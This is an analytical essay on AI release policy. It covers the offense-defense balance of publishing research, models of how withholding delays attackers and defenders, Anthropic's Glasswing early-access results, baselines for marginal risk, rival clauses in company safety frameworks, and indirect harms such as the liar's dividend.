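In February 2019 OpenAI held back the largest version of GPT-2, a model that wrote plausible text, because it feared people would use it to mass-produce fake news and reviews. Critics replied with an argument from computer security, where researchers usually publish flaws after giving the software's maker time to fix them. *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (Shevlane and Dafoe, 2020) examines whether that argument applies to AI research.

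Shevlane and Dafoe first consider what would happen without publication. New knowledge most helps attackers in what they call a "Goldilocks zone", who can use it but would not have discovered it themselves or got it from one another. Who falls in the zone depends on what the developer releases. A paper may be enough for a skilled researcher, while finished weights also help people who could never have afforded to train a model.

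Defenders gain in the same way, but they also need a defence that works and a way to get it to everyone at risk. Both are unusually easy with software. A programmer can often write a patch within weeks, the patch removes the flaw completely, and automatic updates deliver it to users. Other weaknesses are much harder to repair. In 2003 a researcher showed how to work out a building's master key from one ordinary key, and the only complete remedy was to replace the master-key system. Some viruses, such as HIV, still have no effective vaccine after decades of research. A centrifuge design for enriching uranium helps a country build a bomb but doesn't help its neighbours shelter from one.

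AI misuse often exploits people's habits rather than their software. In one case, criminals used artificial speech to imitate a chief executive's voice on the phone. No software update can stop people trusting familiar voices, and people would lose something if they stopped. Detection software may help, but attackers can use it too. In experiments with Grover, an early generator of fake news articles, researchers used a detector to discard the articles it caught, and the remaining ones were harder to detect.

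Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively conclude that publishing AI research harms security more often than publishing software flaws does. A model that finds software flaws is therefore one of the best cases for the fourth premise, which is weaker for models that help with fraud or biology.

### When both sides search harder

If everyone gets the flaw-finding model, criminals and programmers will both find more flaws. Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?*, modelled which side gains. Suppose a program has N flaws, attackers find A of them, defenders find D, and the two sides search independently. Defenders miss a share (N − D)/N of the flaws, so the expected number that only the attackers know about is

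A × (N − D) / N.

If a program has 100 flaws and attackers and defenders each find 10, attackers can expect to have nine that defenders have missed. That number rises to 25 if each side finds 50, then falls to nine if each finds 90 and to zero if each finds all 100. More searching helps attackers at first because the two sides mostly find different flaws, but it later helps defenders because they have found nearly all of them. Similarly, half a border wall gives much less than half the protection of a full one, because an invader can go round it.

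In early 2026, software was probably still far from the stage at which more searching helps defenders. Mozilla evidently missed many vulnerabilities when it searched version 148 of its Firefox browser with an older Claude model. It found 271 in version 150 with Mythos Preview, more than ten times as many as in version 148, according to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026).

Defenders do better if they and attackers tend to find the same flaws, and Garfinkel and Dafoe suggest that automated tools may make such overlap more common. Defenders, at least, seem to find some of the same flaws as one another. VulnCheck, a security company, noted that a team called AISLE had found and fixed a flaw in the encryption software OpenSSL well before Anthropic reported it.

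However, the formula treats a flaw as harmless as soon as defenders find it. Suppose they repair only a share f of the flaws they find. The number that attackers can use is then

A × (N − f × D) / N.

If f is a half or less, more searching by both sides always helps attackers. When both have found all 100 flaws, attackers can still use at least 50. The fourth premise therefore depends at least as much on how quickly people repair flaws as on who has the best tool for finding them.

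### Whom withholding delays

*Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026) models how withholding an AI capability delays only people who have no other route to an equivalent one. A spy agency might steal the weights, distil the model or use a foreign one. A small hospital often can't do any of these, so withholding may delay the hospital more than the agency.

Commey assumes that each group finds an adequate substitute at its own constant rate, λ per year. The average wait is then 1/λ years, and the chance of still having no substitute after t years is e^(−λt). If λ is 2, for example, the average wait is six months, and the chance of still having no substitute after a year is about 14%.

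Let q be the amount of useful capability that the model gives a group. If the developer withholds the model, the group's expected capability after t years is q × (1 − exp(−λt)), because it may have found a substitute by then. If the developer releases it at once, the group has q. The release therefore adds

q × exp(−λt).

The first and last rows of the table are Commey's own examples. The middle row uses the same rates as the last row, but with the model equally useful to both sides.

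| Case, after one year | Attackers' λ and q | Defenders' λ and q | Added to attackers | Added to defenders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defenders find substitutes faster | 0.2 and 1 | 1.5 and 1 | 0.82 | 0.22 |
| Attackers find substitutes faster | 2 and 1 | 0.5 and 1 | 0.14 | 0.61 |
| Attackers find substitutes faster, but the model is five times as useful to them | 2 and 5 | 0.5 and 1 | 0.68 | 0.61 |

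In the first case, release helps attackers almost four times as much as it helps defenders, because most defenders would have found a substitute within the year anyway. Supporters of release usually have the middle case in mind. In the last case, attackers have good alternatives but still gain more than defenders, because the capability suits attack much better than defence.

The attackers in the table are determined actors, whom Commey calls sophisticated adversaries. Opportunistic users hardly look for substitutes, so their λ is close to zero and a release gives them almost all of q. Uplift trials can help estimate q, but they don't measure λ.

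To convert gains in capability into benefits and harms, Commey multiplies each group's gain by the good or harm that the group does with one unit of capability, then adds a penalty because nobody can recall open weights. The middle row can illustrate this with some invented values. If one unit lets defenders prevent £100 million of damage, their gain of 0.61 prevents £61 million. If one unit lets determined attackers do £100 million of damage, their gain of 0.14 does £14 million. If opportunistic users, who gain a full unit, do £30 million of damage and the penalty is £10 million, the total harm is £54 million and the release has a net benefit of £7 million. If opportunistic users do £40 million of damage instead, the release has a net harm of £3 million.

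Commey also considers a hostile state that already has an equivalent model. Withholding the model takes nothing from that state and may deprive defenders of a useful tool, so it makes sense only if it prevents enough misuse by others, or enough lasting damage, to make up for that loss. This is a strong argument against withholding a model solely to keep it from a government that already has an equivalent.

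### Four release policies

The model compares four policies:

- **Controlled access:** the developer hosts the model or limits who can use it, and never publishes the weights.
- **Defenders first:** selected defenders get the model, and the developer publishes the weights after a set period.
- **Safeguarded open weights:** the developer publishes the weights at once, with safeguards built in.
- **Minimally restricted open weights:** the developer publishes the weights at once, with few safeguards.

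Commey assumes safeguards on open weights deter only opportunistic users. In the main example, they prevent 62% of opportunistic misuse and make the model 13% less effective for defenders. Safeguards that an expert can remove can therefore still be worth having if the misuse they prevent outweighs the trouble they cause honest users.

In that example, determined attackers take about 1.05 years on average to find a substitute, and defenders take about 1.43. The best option is to give defenders the model 1.72 years early, which does slightly better than publishing safeguarded weights at once. Commey warns against reading this as advice on how long to wait, partly because the analysis capped the period at two years.

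Commey then varied thirteen inputs together and recorded which policy did best in each of 2,048 combinations. Commey used a main set of input ranges, a narrower set and a wider one. The table gives results for the main and wider sets.

| Best policy | Main ranges | Wider ranges |
|---|---|---|
| Safeguarded open weights | 43.6% | 33.4% |
| Defenders first | 31.3% | 23.7% |
| Controlled access | 18.3% | 32.3% |
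| Minimally restricted open weights | 6.8% | 10.6% |

With the narrower ranges, controlled access did best in 7.7% of combinations, less than a quarter of its share with the wider ranges. Commey chose the inputs as illustrations and didn't estimate them from data, so the 43.6% share of combinations for publishing safeguarded weights isn't the probability that publishing them is right. Nobody has measured how long determined attackers or ordinary defenders need to find a substitute, or how much harm newly enabled opportunistic users would do.

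In this model, the case for restriction depends more on how much harm casual users would do than on whether determined attackers such as spies have other sources, although public debate often concentrates on spies. Controlled access did best in 25.3% of the combinations of inputs when determined attackers were in the slowest quarter of the main range for finding another source, but in only 12.9% when they were in the fastest quarter. The share rose from 2.5% to 38.2% as opportunistic misuse went from the lowest quarter of its range to the highest.

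The everyday benefits of open weights, such as privacy and competition, matter about as much as the speed of determined attackers. Commey varied the size of these benefits but always ranked the four policies in the same order, with open weights at the top. A different ranking would give different shares. The model also assumes that groups find substitutes independently, which would be wrong if a leak gave the capability to everyone at once.

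### When early access is worth having

Early access gives defenders a head start only if they deploy protection before determined attackers find a substitute and before the developer releases the model to everyone. Let μ be the rate at which selected defenders finish deploying protection, λS the rate at which determined attackers find a substitute, and τ the length of the early-access period in years.

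The chance that neither side has finished by time t is exp(−μt) × exp(−λSt), which equals exp(−(μ + λS)t). If neither has, the chance that defenders finish in the next short interval dt is μdt. Adding up these chances from the start of the period to its end gives the chance that defenders finish first:

∫₀^τ μ × exp(−(μ + λS)t) dt = μ/(μ + λS) × (1 − exp(−(μ + λS)τ)).

The fraction is the chance that defenders would beat attackers if the period never ended. The part in brackets is the chance that at least one side finishes before the period ends. The first row below is Commey's example of a nearly useless period, and the other rows apply the same formula to different values.

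| Case | μ | λS | Early access lasts | Chance that defenders finish first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow defenders, fast attackers | 0.5 | 4 | 1 year | 11% |
| Slow defenders, fast attackers | 0.5 | 4 | Forever | 11% |
| Defenders five times as fast | 2.5 | 4 | 1 year | 38% |
| Fast defenders, slower attackers | 2.5 | 0.95 | 3 months | 42% |
| Fast defenders, slower attackers | 2.5 | 0.95 | 1 year | 70% |

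In the first two rows, defenders need two years on average and attackers need three months. Longer early access would achieve almost nothing, because attackers usually finish first, well before the first year is over. Helping defenders work faster would be much more useful. In the last two rows, both sides are slow enough that extending early access from three months to a year prevents many defenders from running out of time. Commey recommends tying the end of early access to milestones such as tested patches, rather than to the calendar alone.

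### What early access achieved in 2026

The best evidence comes from Project Glasswing, Anthropic's early-access programme for Mythos Preview. Its launch partners in April included Amazon Web Services, Apple, Cisco, CrowdStrike, Google, JPMorganChase, the Linux Foundation, Microsoft and Palo Alto Networks (Help Net Security, *Anthropic*, 2026). In *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025) similarly recommend limiting dangerous models to vetted users and using AI to patch critical infrastructure quickly. Unlike in Commey's second policy, Anthropic has followed Glasswing with safeguarded hosted access rather than open weights.

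Organisations that could repair their own code made quick progress. By 22 May, Anthropic and its partners had found more than 10,000 flaws they rated high or critical in severity. The internet company Cloudflare found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them high or critical, and Mozilla fixed all 271 vulnerabilities it found in Firefox. Anthropic also reports that business customers used Opus 4.7, a less capable model already on general sale, to patch more than 2,100 vulnerabilities in three weeks. Defenders could evidently do plenty of useful work without the most dangerous model.

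Progress was much slower among the volunteers who maintain open-source software. Anthropic (2026) publishes a dashboard of the flaws its models have found in such projects.

| Open-source flaws | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Possible flaws found | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Patched | 97 | 629 |
| Patched, as a share of those reported | 6% | 12% |

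Checking the possible flaws was the first bottleneck. By November, outside security firms had reviewed only 6,376 of them and confirmed 94.2% of those as real. Anthropic sent many others to maintainers without this check. According to *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026), Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the data-transfer program curl, examined 34 of the 45 reports he received and found that 19 did not describe vulnerabilities and six described real but minor ones. The high confirmation rate may therefore not apply to unreviewed reports.

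Repair was the second bottleneck. Some maintainers asked Anthropic to slow down because they needed more time to write patches. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) describes the results as looking like "a staggering failure" because Anthropic's public ledger marked only 217 of the 37,966 findings as fixed. But the dashboard counts 629 patches, and most of the findings had not yet reached anyone who could repair them. The 12% in the table is a fairer measure of how maintainers responded, though it is still low.

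VulnCheck also traced 442 entries in the public catalogue of vulnerabilities to Anthropic and found that attackers had exploited only two of them. Most of the flaws may never have been very useful to criminals, or early access may have achieved its aim of repairing flaws before attackers learned of them. The count is consistent with both explanations, and it leaves out flaws that Anthropic hasn't yet made public.

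The dashboard allows a rough estimate of μ for open-source software. The average of two weeks to patch a serious bug, which Anthropic reported in May, can include only bugs that already have a patch. Maintainers had received 1,596 reports by 22 May. Even if all 629 patches by 2 November were for those reports, maintainers had fixed only 39% of them after more than five months, which implies a rate of at most about 1.1 a year. If determined attackers take six months on average to get an equivalent model, roughly the lag of open-weight models on cyber tests, λS is 2 a year. The chance that a reported flaw is patched before attackers get the model is then at most slightly more than a third, however long early access lasts.

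This estimate could be too pessimistic. The dashboard misses some patches, maintainers may sensibly leave minor flaws until last, and an attacker with an equivalent model still has to find the particular flaw. On the other hand, the dashboard doesn't measure how many users have installed the patches.

To speed up repairs, Anthropic announced a fund in August of $35 million in credits for its models, to help organisations patch open-source software and automate parts of the work. The credits could raise μ if they pay for well-tested patches, but they will lengthen the queue if they mostly pay for more scanning.

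Early access also leaves out defenders who weren't selected for it, and ordinary safeguards can block them when they most need the model, as happened to Hugging Face when it tried to investigate the attack on its servers. Commey suggests two remedies that don't require public release. Hospitals, power companies and national response teams could keep a vetted model on their own machines for emergencies. Alternatively, a developer could loosen restrictions for identified responders during a particular incident, keep a secure record of how they use the model, and review the record afterwards.

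## Measuring added risk: the choice of baseline

The fifth premise of the no-difference argument is that a release adds only a little to existing risk. Whether that is true depends partly on the baseline, the state of the world against which a developer measures added risk. The same flaw-finding model could look dangerous compared with the tools of 2023 and nearly harmless compared with a model that a rival released last month.

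### A framework for comparing risks

Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, proposed six steps for working out whether open-weight models increase a particular kind of misuse:

1. Identify the threat, including who would carry it out and with what resources.
2. Describe the risk that exists without open-weight models.
3. Describe the existing defences.
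4. Look for evidence that open-weight models add to the risk despite those defences.
5. Consider how easily people could defend against the addition.
6. State the uncertainties and assumptions.

They checked seven earlier studies against these steps and found six incomplete. Four of the seven, including those on biological weapons and cyberattacks, gave no evidence about marginal risk. The studies could still be right about the danger, but on their own they didn't show that open weights had increased it.

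Comparing a model with existing tools is sound in principle. If a model only repeats information about a pathogen that is already on Wikipedia, withholding the model doesn't keep that information from anyone. Email filters may catch a fraudulent message whether a person or a model wrote it. Without the comparison, a developer would attribute harm to its model that would have happened anyway.

"Marginal" risk here means additional risk, as in economics, and it can be large. Kapoor and colleagues judged the marginal risk of open-weight models to be low for automated searches for software flaws, since attackers already had other tools and defenders could use AI too. But they judged it considerable for fake sexual images, because someone could fine-tune an open-weight image model to depict a particular person and share the model with people who had no technical skill, and the available defences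 were weak.

The finding about software flaws also shows how quickly such assessments can go out of date. In early 2024, Kapoor and colleagues knew of no evidence that criminals had used open-weight models to find flaws. They also assumed that defenders would keep better access to the latest tools, and that better models would not dramatically change the offence-defence balance. GLM-5.3 has since built working attacks on Firefox, so anyone assessing the risk has to re-examine those assumptions.

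Kapoor and colleagues did not offer the framework as a complete guide to release decisions. It doesn't weigh added risk against the benefits of release, and it can't cover dangers that nobody has thought of. Developers have also been slow to make the comparisons it requires. In November 2026 Tse and colleagues wrote that most evaluations still didn't systematically compare models with existing tools and other models.

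### Four possible baselines

Suppose criminals would do £160 million of damage a year if the flaw-finding model were available. The table uses invented figures to show how much of that damage the developer would attribute to the model under different baselines.

| Baseline | Yearly damage without the new model | Added by the new model |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | £100 million | £60 million |
| AI of 2023 | £110 million | £50 million |
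| The developer's last model | £150 million | £10 million |
| A competitor's latest model | £155 million | £5 million |

Nobody can observe a world without AI, so the risk without it has to be estimated. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) recommends basing the estimate on how often similar attacks happened in the past, along with case studies and expert review. This doesn't work for risks that AI creates, such as people losing control of an AI system, because there is no earlier rate to compare with. For these, *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) suggests looking at the total risk instead of the added risk.

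The choice of baseline also affects what uplift trials can detect. Hong and colleagues used novices who had only the internet as a baseline, so their comparison could in principle detect help that every leading model provides. Reflection AI compared Beam with Kimi K3, which would not reveal such help even if both models had made novices much more dangerous.

The right baseline depends on what the person making the decision can change. A company deciding whether to publish one model can't remove its competitors' models, so its counterfactual impact is the £5 million in the last row. A government that could restrict all such models would be choosing between £160 million of damage and something much closer to £100 million, so the £5 million figure would understate the effect of its decision.

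Even for a single company, a competitor's model belongs in the baseline only if it will remain available. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) warns developers of open-weight models about this. Publishing weights that only match a hosted model's capabilities can add a lot of risk, because the weights would remain available even if the hosted model's developer withdrew it.

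### How small steps add up

Alaga and Chen (2025), in *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting*, contrast a "pre-AI" baseline, such as the technology of 2023, with a "post-AI" baseline that includes the riskiest models already available. They reviewed developers' safety policies and found them inconsistent about which baseline applies. Under a post-AI baseline, each release becomes part of the comparison for the next, so every model can look safe while the total risk becomes unacceptable.

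Suppose each of ten releases adds 5% to the risk that existed just before it. If the risk starts at R, it ends at

R × 1.05¹⁰ ≈ 1.63 × R,

which is 63% above the start. A rule that allowed each release to add up to 10% to the current risk would permit all ten. A rule that allowed a total increase of 10% above the starting level would block the second release, because 1.05² is 1.1025.

A developer could also get around a limit on each release by making smaller releases. Twenty releases that each add 2.5% would together raise the risk by 64%. If five companies each made two of the ten original releases, each could truthfully say that its own two had added only about 10%.

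The same percentage increase can add different amounts of harm. If yearly damage starts at £100 million and each release raises it by 5%, the first release adds £5 million and the tenth adds £7.8 million. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* recommends stating increases in absolute terms, because a 5% rise in deaths from heart attacks is far worse than a 5% rise in deaths from shark attacks.

A fixed baseline can instead overstate a model's added risk. In 2026 a mediocre model could look dangerous beside the technology of 2023 even if it added nothing to what anyone could already download. *Implementing Frontier AI Frameworks*, a report from the industry body Frontier Model Forum, warns of "risk creep" under a moving baseline but also objects that a fixed one ignores changes in the threat that have nothing to do with AI. A developer can avoid both problems by reporting its model's added risk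 alongside the total risk. Alaga and Chen recommend that developers say which baseline they use, disclose more about the risks, and prepare to bring the total risk down by the time it becomes unacceptable.

### When several developers could each cause the harm

One developer's marginal risk can be tiny even when the total is enormous. Take a deliberately bleak model in which each developer has an independent 80% chance of building an AI system that could kill everyone. The developers are equally likely to get there first, and the first such system decides the outcome. It has a 10% chance of being safe, in which case it prevents any later catastrophe. With n developers, the chance of catastrophe is

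0.9 × (1 − 0.2ⁿ).

| Developers | Chance of catastrophe | Added by the last one |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 72% | 72 percentage points |
| 2 | 86.4% | 14.4 points |
| 3 | 89.28% | 2.88 points |

The third developer adds only 2.88 points. Because the three are identical, each can truthfully say that the risk would fall by only that much if it alone stopped. Those three contributions add up to 8.64 points, so more than 80 points don't appear in any developer's marginal risk, even though the risk would fall to zero if all three stopped.

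Harm of this kind is overdetermined, meaning that it has more causes than it needs, so the total risk can be large even when each developer's marginal risk is small. Whether that excuses any of the developers is a moral question. Marginal risks understate the total much less when disasters are unlikely. If each developer instead had an independent 1% chance of causing a catastrophe, the third developer would add 0.98 percentage points, almost exactly a third of the 2.97% total. A developer's marginal risk is therefore least informative about the total when the total is highest.

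The bleak model also assumes that a new competitor doesn't change how the others behave. If the third developer's arrival made everyone hurry, and the chance that the first system was safe fell from 10% to 5%, the risk would rise to 94.24%. The third developer would then have added 7.84 percentage points, most of them by making everyone hurry.

### How companies use their rivals as a baseline

By October 2025, at least six of the thirteen organisations with published safety frameworks referred to their competitors' models when assessing marginal risk, according to Williams and colleagues. Some of these frameworks let a company relax its safeguards if a rival releases a similar model with weaker ones.

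OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (April 2025) sets the most detailed conditions. OpenAI may adjust its safeguards after rigorously confirming that a rival has released a highly capable model without comparable protection. It must also judge that the change "does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm", announce the change, and remain more protective than the rival. Fortune (2025) reported criticism of the clause when it appeared. OpenAI (2026) later called the framework the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks.

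OpenAI's safety advisers also take into account the risk from other companies' models when they make ordinary decisions about whether a model's safeguards are sufficient. OpenAI doesn't attach the same conditions to that step.

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) uses two baselines. For misuse, it defines dangerous capability levels by comparison with a world without generative AI, so a rival's release can't make a model count as less capable. When deciding whether to release a model, however, the company also considers what is already public. If similarly capable models with few safeguards are available, it reasons, "the marginal risk added by our external deployment is likely low", which can make it more willing to release its own. It may also accept weaker security for the model's weights. The clause allowing this doesn't commit the company to announcing such a judgement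 or to staying more protective than the rival.

Meta's *Frontier AI Framework* (2025) used a stricter causal test. It classed a model as "critical" only if a catastrophic scenario "would not occur without this particular model". Meta would stop developing a critical model if it couldn't reduce the risk. Read literally, the test excludes overdetermined harm. If two companies had equally dangerous models, the scenario could still occur if either model were absent, so neither would be critical. Either could still count as high-risk, because Meta defined that level by uplift. In April 2026, Meta announced a "significantly updated and more rigorous" successor in *Scaling How We Build and Test Our Most Advanced AI* (2026).

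### How Anthropic's policy changed

Anthropic's first policy, from 2023, allowed it to loosen its restrictions because of a competitor only in an "extreme emergency", and only after consulting governments. In October 2024 it widened the exception so that it could lower its safeguards if another developer had passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's danger thresholds without equivalent protection. The May 2025 version said that "the incremental increase in risk attributable to us would be small" in such a case. Anthropic also promised to acknowledge the overall risk and press the US government to regulate.

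Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026 and gave several reasons (Anthropic, 2026). Its tests often could not establish whether a model had crossed a threshold, which made it harder to persuade others to act, and governments had moved slowly. A single company might also be unable to provide some of the protections that future models could need. For example, the research organisation RAND had described its highest standard for protecting model weights from spies as "currently not possible".

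Anthropic therefore separated what it would do whatever its rivals did from what it thought the whole industry should do. Williams and Freund note in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that the company kept its existing protections but dropped its implied promise to pause if it couldn't keep risks acceptable.

They also note that the default has changed. Under the old policy, Anthropic planned strong safeguards for future models and could lower them if its rivals' were weaker. Under the new one, it starts with more modest commitments and adds to them if its rivals do the same or if it has a clear lead. The change matters most when Anthropic can't tell what its rivals are doing, because the old policy would then have kept the stronger safeguards in place, while the new one keeps the weaker ones.

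Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (version 3.4, effective 8 July 2026) presents the problem as one of collective action. Anthropic argues that if one developer paused while others continued, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the developer that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. The company says this situation hasn't yet arisen but is likely enough to prepare for.

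The policy includes some protection against risk creep. Anthropic promises to publish a risk report every three to six months and to assess the absolute risk that remains after its safeguards. It also promises to acknowledge when its models pose significant absolute risks, even if they add relatively little to the risk from other developers' models.

Anthropic must provide further analysis if it judges the industry-wide risk to be high but goes ahead partly because its own contribution is small. It must compare its capabilities and safeguards with its rivals', explain how the comparison affected its decision, set out the benefits of continuing, and describe what it did to warn the public and encourage regulation. The chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy normally approve a risk report. If marginal risk plays a major role in the decision, the board and the Long-Term Benefit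 Trust, an outside body that helps choose the board, must approve it too.

Some of the new commitments require Anthropic to be stricter depending on what its competitors do. For example, if Anthropic is about to build a model that can automate AI research, and has clear evidence that nobody else will do so soon, it will delay as needed until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. It also promises to make a significant effort to match any competitor's safeguard that is much better than its own, if it can do so at similar or lower cost.

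Publishing the absolute risk makes a series of small increases easier to notice, but it doesn't limit the total risk. Williams and Freund expect that a report of unacceptable risk would alarm people less than a pause would. They also object that Anthropic still largely judges its own progress. Even so, they prefer the new policy to a promise the company might not have kept. They argue that the old exception would have given Anthropic an incentive to claim that its added risk was small even when it wasn't.

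### Judging a rival from outside

To use a competitor clause properly, a company has to establish that a rival's model is as dangerous as its own, that the rival's safeguards are weaker, and that relaxing its own would add little risk. Williams and colleagues doubt that companies can do this reliably. In May 2025 Anthropic was unsure whether Claude Opus 4 had crossed a danger threshold, and it used the stricter safeguards as a precaution. It would know much less about a rival's model. Rivals may exaggerate what their models can do and keep some safeguards secret, and a company that wants to release its model has an incentive to conclude that the conditions are met.

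Even if a company judged its rival correctly, relaxing its own safeguards would leave the risk of misuse unchanged only if everyone those safeguards had stopped would have misused the rival's model instead, which is doubtful. The argument is weaker still for accidents, because the harm depends on how many people use the unsafe product. If one chatbot sometimes gives dangerous medical advice and a second company relaxes its safeguards against doing so, it exposes its own users, most of whom would not have switched to the first chatbot.

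Williams and colleagues describe two ways standards could then fall. One careless developer could set off a rapid race to the bottom, or many companies could each accept a small increase in risk until the total was large. Suppose five companies block 90% of harmful requests and a sixth blocks only 50%. If the five promised only to stay ahead of the sixth, they could all drop to blocking 51%. OpenAI's other condition, that overall risk must not meaningfully increase, should prevent this, but only if OpenAI can measure the effect on risk.

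Open-weight models could push the standard lower, because users can remove their safeguards. The short lag between closed and open-weight models on cyber tests suggests that a company could justify relaxing its own safeguards within months of reaching each new capability, if it treated an equally capable open-weight model as sufficient reason.

Other industries also compare new products with existing ones, but usually to stop standards from falling. Williams and colleagues cite a principle in European transport regulation that a new system must be at least as safe as the state of the art. They find it hard to imagine an aviation company persuading a regulator to let it lower its safety measures because a competitor had caused more deaths.

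Forecasts make the problem worse. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* warns that if companies include their rivals' expected models in the baseline, each may behave recklessly partly because it expects the others to. For example, two developers could each move a release from June to May, then cite the other's early release as proof that waiting would have been pointless.

### What a careful developer gives up

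The companies reply that strict safeguards can also backfire if only one developer adopts them. Google DeepMind argues that some protections are much less valuable unless the whole industry uses them. The Frontier Model Forum adds that a fixed standard could hold back the companies that follow it while others proceed with weaker safeguards. Anthropic develops this argument furthest in its worry about who would set the pace.

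In the bleak model of three developers, the third developer can lower the risk by taking part if it is careful enough. If its system had a 50% chance of being safe instead of 10%, the risk with all three would be about 76%, compared with 86.4% if it dropped out. Its participation lowers the risk as long as its system's chance of being safe is above about 19%, nearly twice that of the other developers' systems.

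But this result assumes that the careful developer is as likely as the others to finish first. If its precautions slow it down, much of the benefit disappears. If it drops the precautions to keep up, it becomes less likely to be safe, and once that chance is below 19%, its participation makes the world more dangerous. Every developer also has reason to think of itself as the careful one, and outsiders have little way to check.

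The argument applies much more strongly to a long pause than to a safeguard that costs little. Anthropic reports that it acted alone, and at reasonable cost, when it introduced its current protections against chemical and biological misuse. It promises to keep protections at least as strong whatever its rivals do. A competitor's carelessness would not have justified omitting these protections.

A rule that binds every leading developer would remove much of the disadvantage of adopting the expensive measures alone. Williams and Freund think Anthropic's own reasoning should have led it to campaign harder for such rules. Amodei later proposed one, a mandatory wait for American developers.

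## Harm beyond the direct victims: distrust, defensive costs and overloaded institutions

The harm from a release can exceed the sum of the individual misuses, contrary to the sixth premise of the no-difference argument. People change their behaviour because an attack is possible, even if none comes, and separate misuses can do more harm together than they would one at a time. Developers who estimate added risk usually count attacks and the damage they do, so their estimates can leave out these effects.

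### Costs that need no attack

Let q be the chance of an attack as a potential victim sees it, L the loss it would cause, and c the cost of a precaution that would prevent it. The precaution seems worthwhile when

q × L > c.

Suppose a new model can imitate anyone's voice, and 100,000 companies each estimate a 2% chance of losing £1 million to a fake call from the boss. Each company's expected loss is £20,000, so it pays £10,000 for a system that confirms payments another way. If the system works perfectly, nobody loses money to fraud and a list of misuses would be empty, but the companies have spent £1 billion on protection.

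If their fears were accurate, the companies were right to spend £1 billion on the system, because it prevented £2 billion of expected fraud. If the true chance of fraud was only 0.2%, they spent £1 billion to prevent £200 million. The cost of a release therefore depends on what people believe about it as well as on what criminals do with it. If equally good voice tools were already free, the companies would have needed the system anyway, and the release isn't responsible for the cost. OpenAI and Anthropic are taking a real precaution of this kind by replacing their weak cryptography early.

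Threats work in the same way. If a government sees a 10% chance that a rival will shut down the country's power grid, which would cost the country £20 billion, it should be willing to give up anything worth less than £2 billion to remove the danger, so the rival can gain a concession without attacking.

Mistrust can also make two states arm when neither wants to. Suppose each would lose £10 billion if only the other had AI cyberweapons, and could prevent that loss by building its own for £500 million. Building then lowers a state's expected loss if it sees more than a 5% chance that the other is building in secret. Neither can inspect the other's computers, so both may build even if both would have kept a promise not to. Each will then find evidence of the other's programme and conclude that it was right to worry. Inspections could prevent this by lowering each state's estimate of the chance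 that the other is building, without taking any capability away from either.

Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019), in *Thinking About Risks From AI*, describe how AI could indirectly contribute to war by weakening nuclear deterrence. A state deters attack partly by keeping weapons that would survive a first strike. If AI made hidden missiles and submarines easier to find, even a state with defensive aims might feel pressure to escalate first in a crisis, and the war that followed could be fought without AI. Zwetsloot and Dafoe say how plausible this is remains to be seen, and no such crisis has tested it.

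Individuals often can't afford elaborate defences, so they may avoid the danger instead. After people used Grok to undress strangers in photos on X, a woman who wasn't targeted might reasonably have deleted her own photos or decided not to stand for the local council. If 1,000 women see what happened to one victim and 1% of them withdraw from public life, ten women withdraw for every victim, and voters lose any who would have stood for office. This effect is hard to measure because people rarely announce a decision not to do something.

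### The liar's dividend

Realistic fakes can also help people dismiss genuine evidence. The law professors Bobby Chesney and Danielle Citron call this advantage the "liar's dividend". They expect it to grow as the public learns how realistic fakes have become, according to the Brennan Center's *Deepfakes, Elections, and Shrinking the Liar’s Dividend*.

Suppose a court sees 1,000 genuine recordings a year and ten fakes that it can't distinguish from them. Any one recording is then about 99% likely to be genuine. If the number of fakes rises to 250, the figure falls to 80%, even for recordings of people whom nobody has ever faked. If the court requires 95% confidence, no genuine recording is sufficient on its own once there are 53 fakes.

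*The Liar's Dividend* (Schiff, Schiff and Bueno, 2024) tested whether politicians benefit from calling real scandals fake. The researchers ran five online experiments with 15,287 American adults between February 2021 and November 2022. Each participant read about or watched a real scandal in which one of four former politicians had made an offensive or embarrassing remark. The researchers then randomly chose how the politician responded.

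In four of the experiments, some participants saw no response and others saw a false claim that the story was misinformation. One version of the claim emphasised how hard it is to know what is true, and another blamed the politician's opponents. The remaining experiment compared the first version with an apology and with a simple denial. Participants then said how willing they were to support, defend, vote for and donate to the politician. The table gives the effects in standard deviations, a unit based on how much people's answers vary. The first two rows pool four experiments.

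| Scandal | Politician's claim | Compared with | Change in support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text | Hard to know what is true | No response | +0.17 |
| Text | Opponents are to blame | No response | +0.21 |
| Video, February 2021 | Either version | No response | No significant effect |
| Video, November 2022 | Hard to know what is true | No response | No significant effect |
| Video, November 2022 | Opponents are to blame | No response | +0.14 |
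| Text | Hard to know what is true | Apology | +0.10 |
| Text | Hard to know what is true | Simple denial | +0.06 (not significant) |

The gains in support after written reports were large for a single short statement. In the first experiment, 44% of people who saw no response said they would not support the politician, compared with 32% to 34% of those who saw a false claim. Even people who favoured the other party became less hostile towards the politician.

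Three of the four tests with video found no significant effect. The exception came just after the 2022 elections, when partisan feeling may have been unusually strong. By then, 92% of participants had also heard of deepfakes, up from 78% in the first experiment.

The effect on belief was less clear. In the last experiment, the share of participants who believed that the politician had made the remark fell from 44% to about 35%. Earlier experiments, which asked a vaguer question, found no significant fall. The false claims also did not significantly reduce trust in the media compared with no response. Trust was lower after a false claim than after an apology, but that may be because an apology confirms that the journalists were right.

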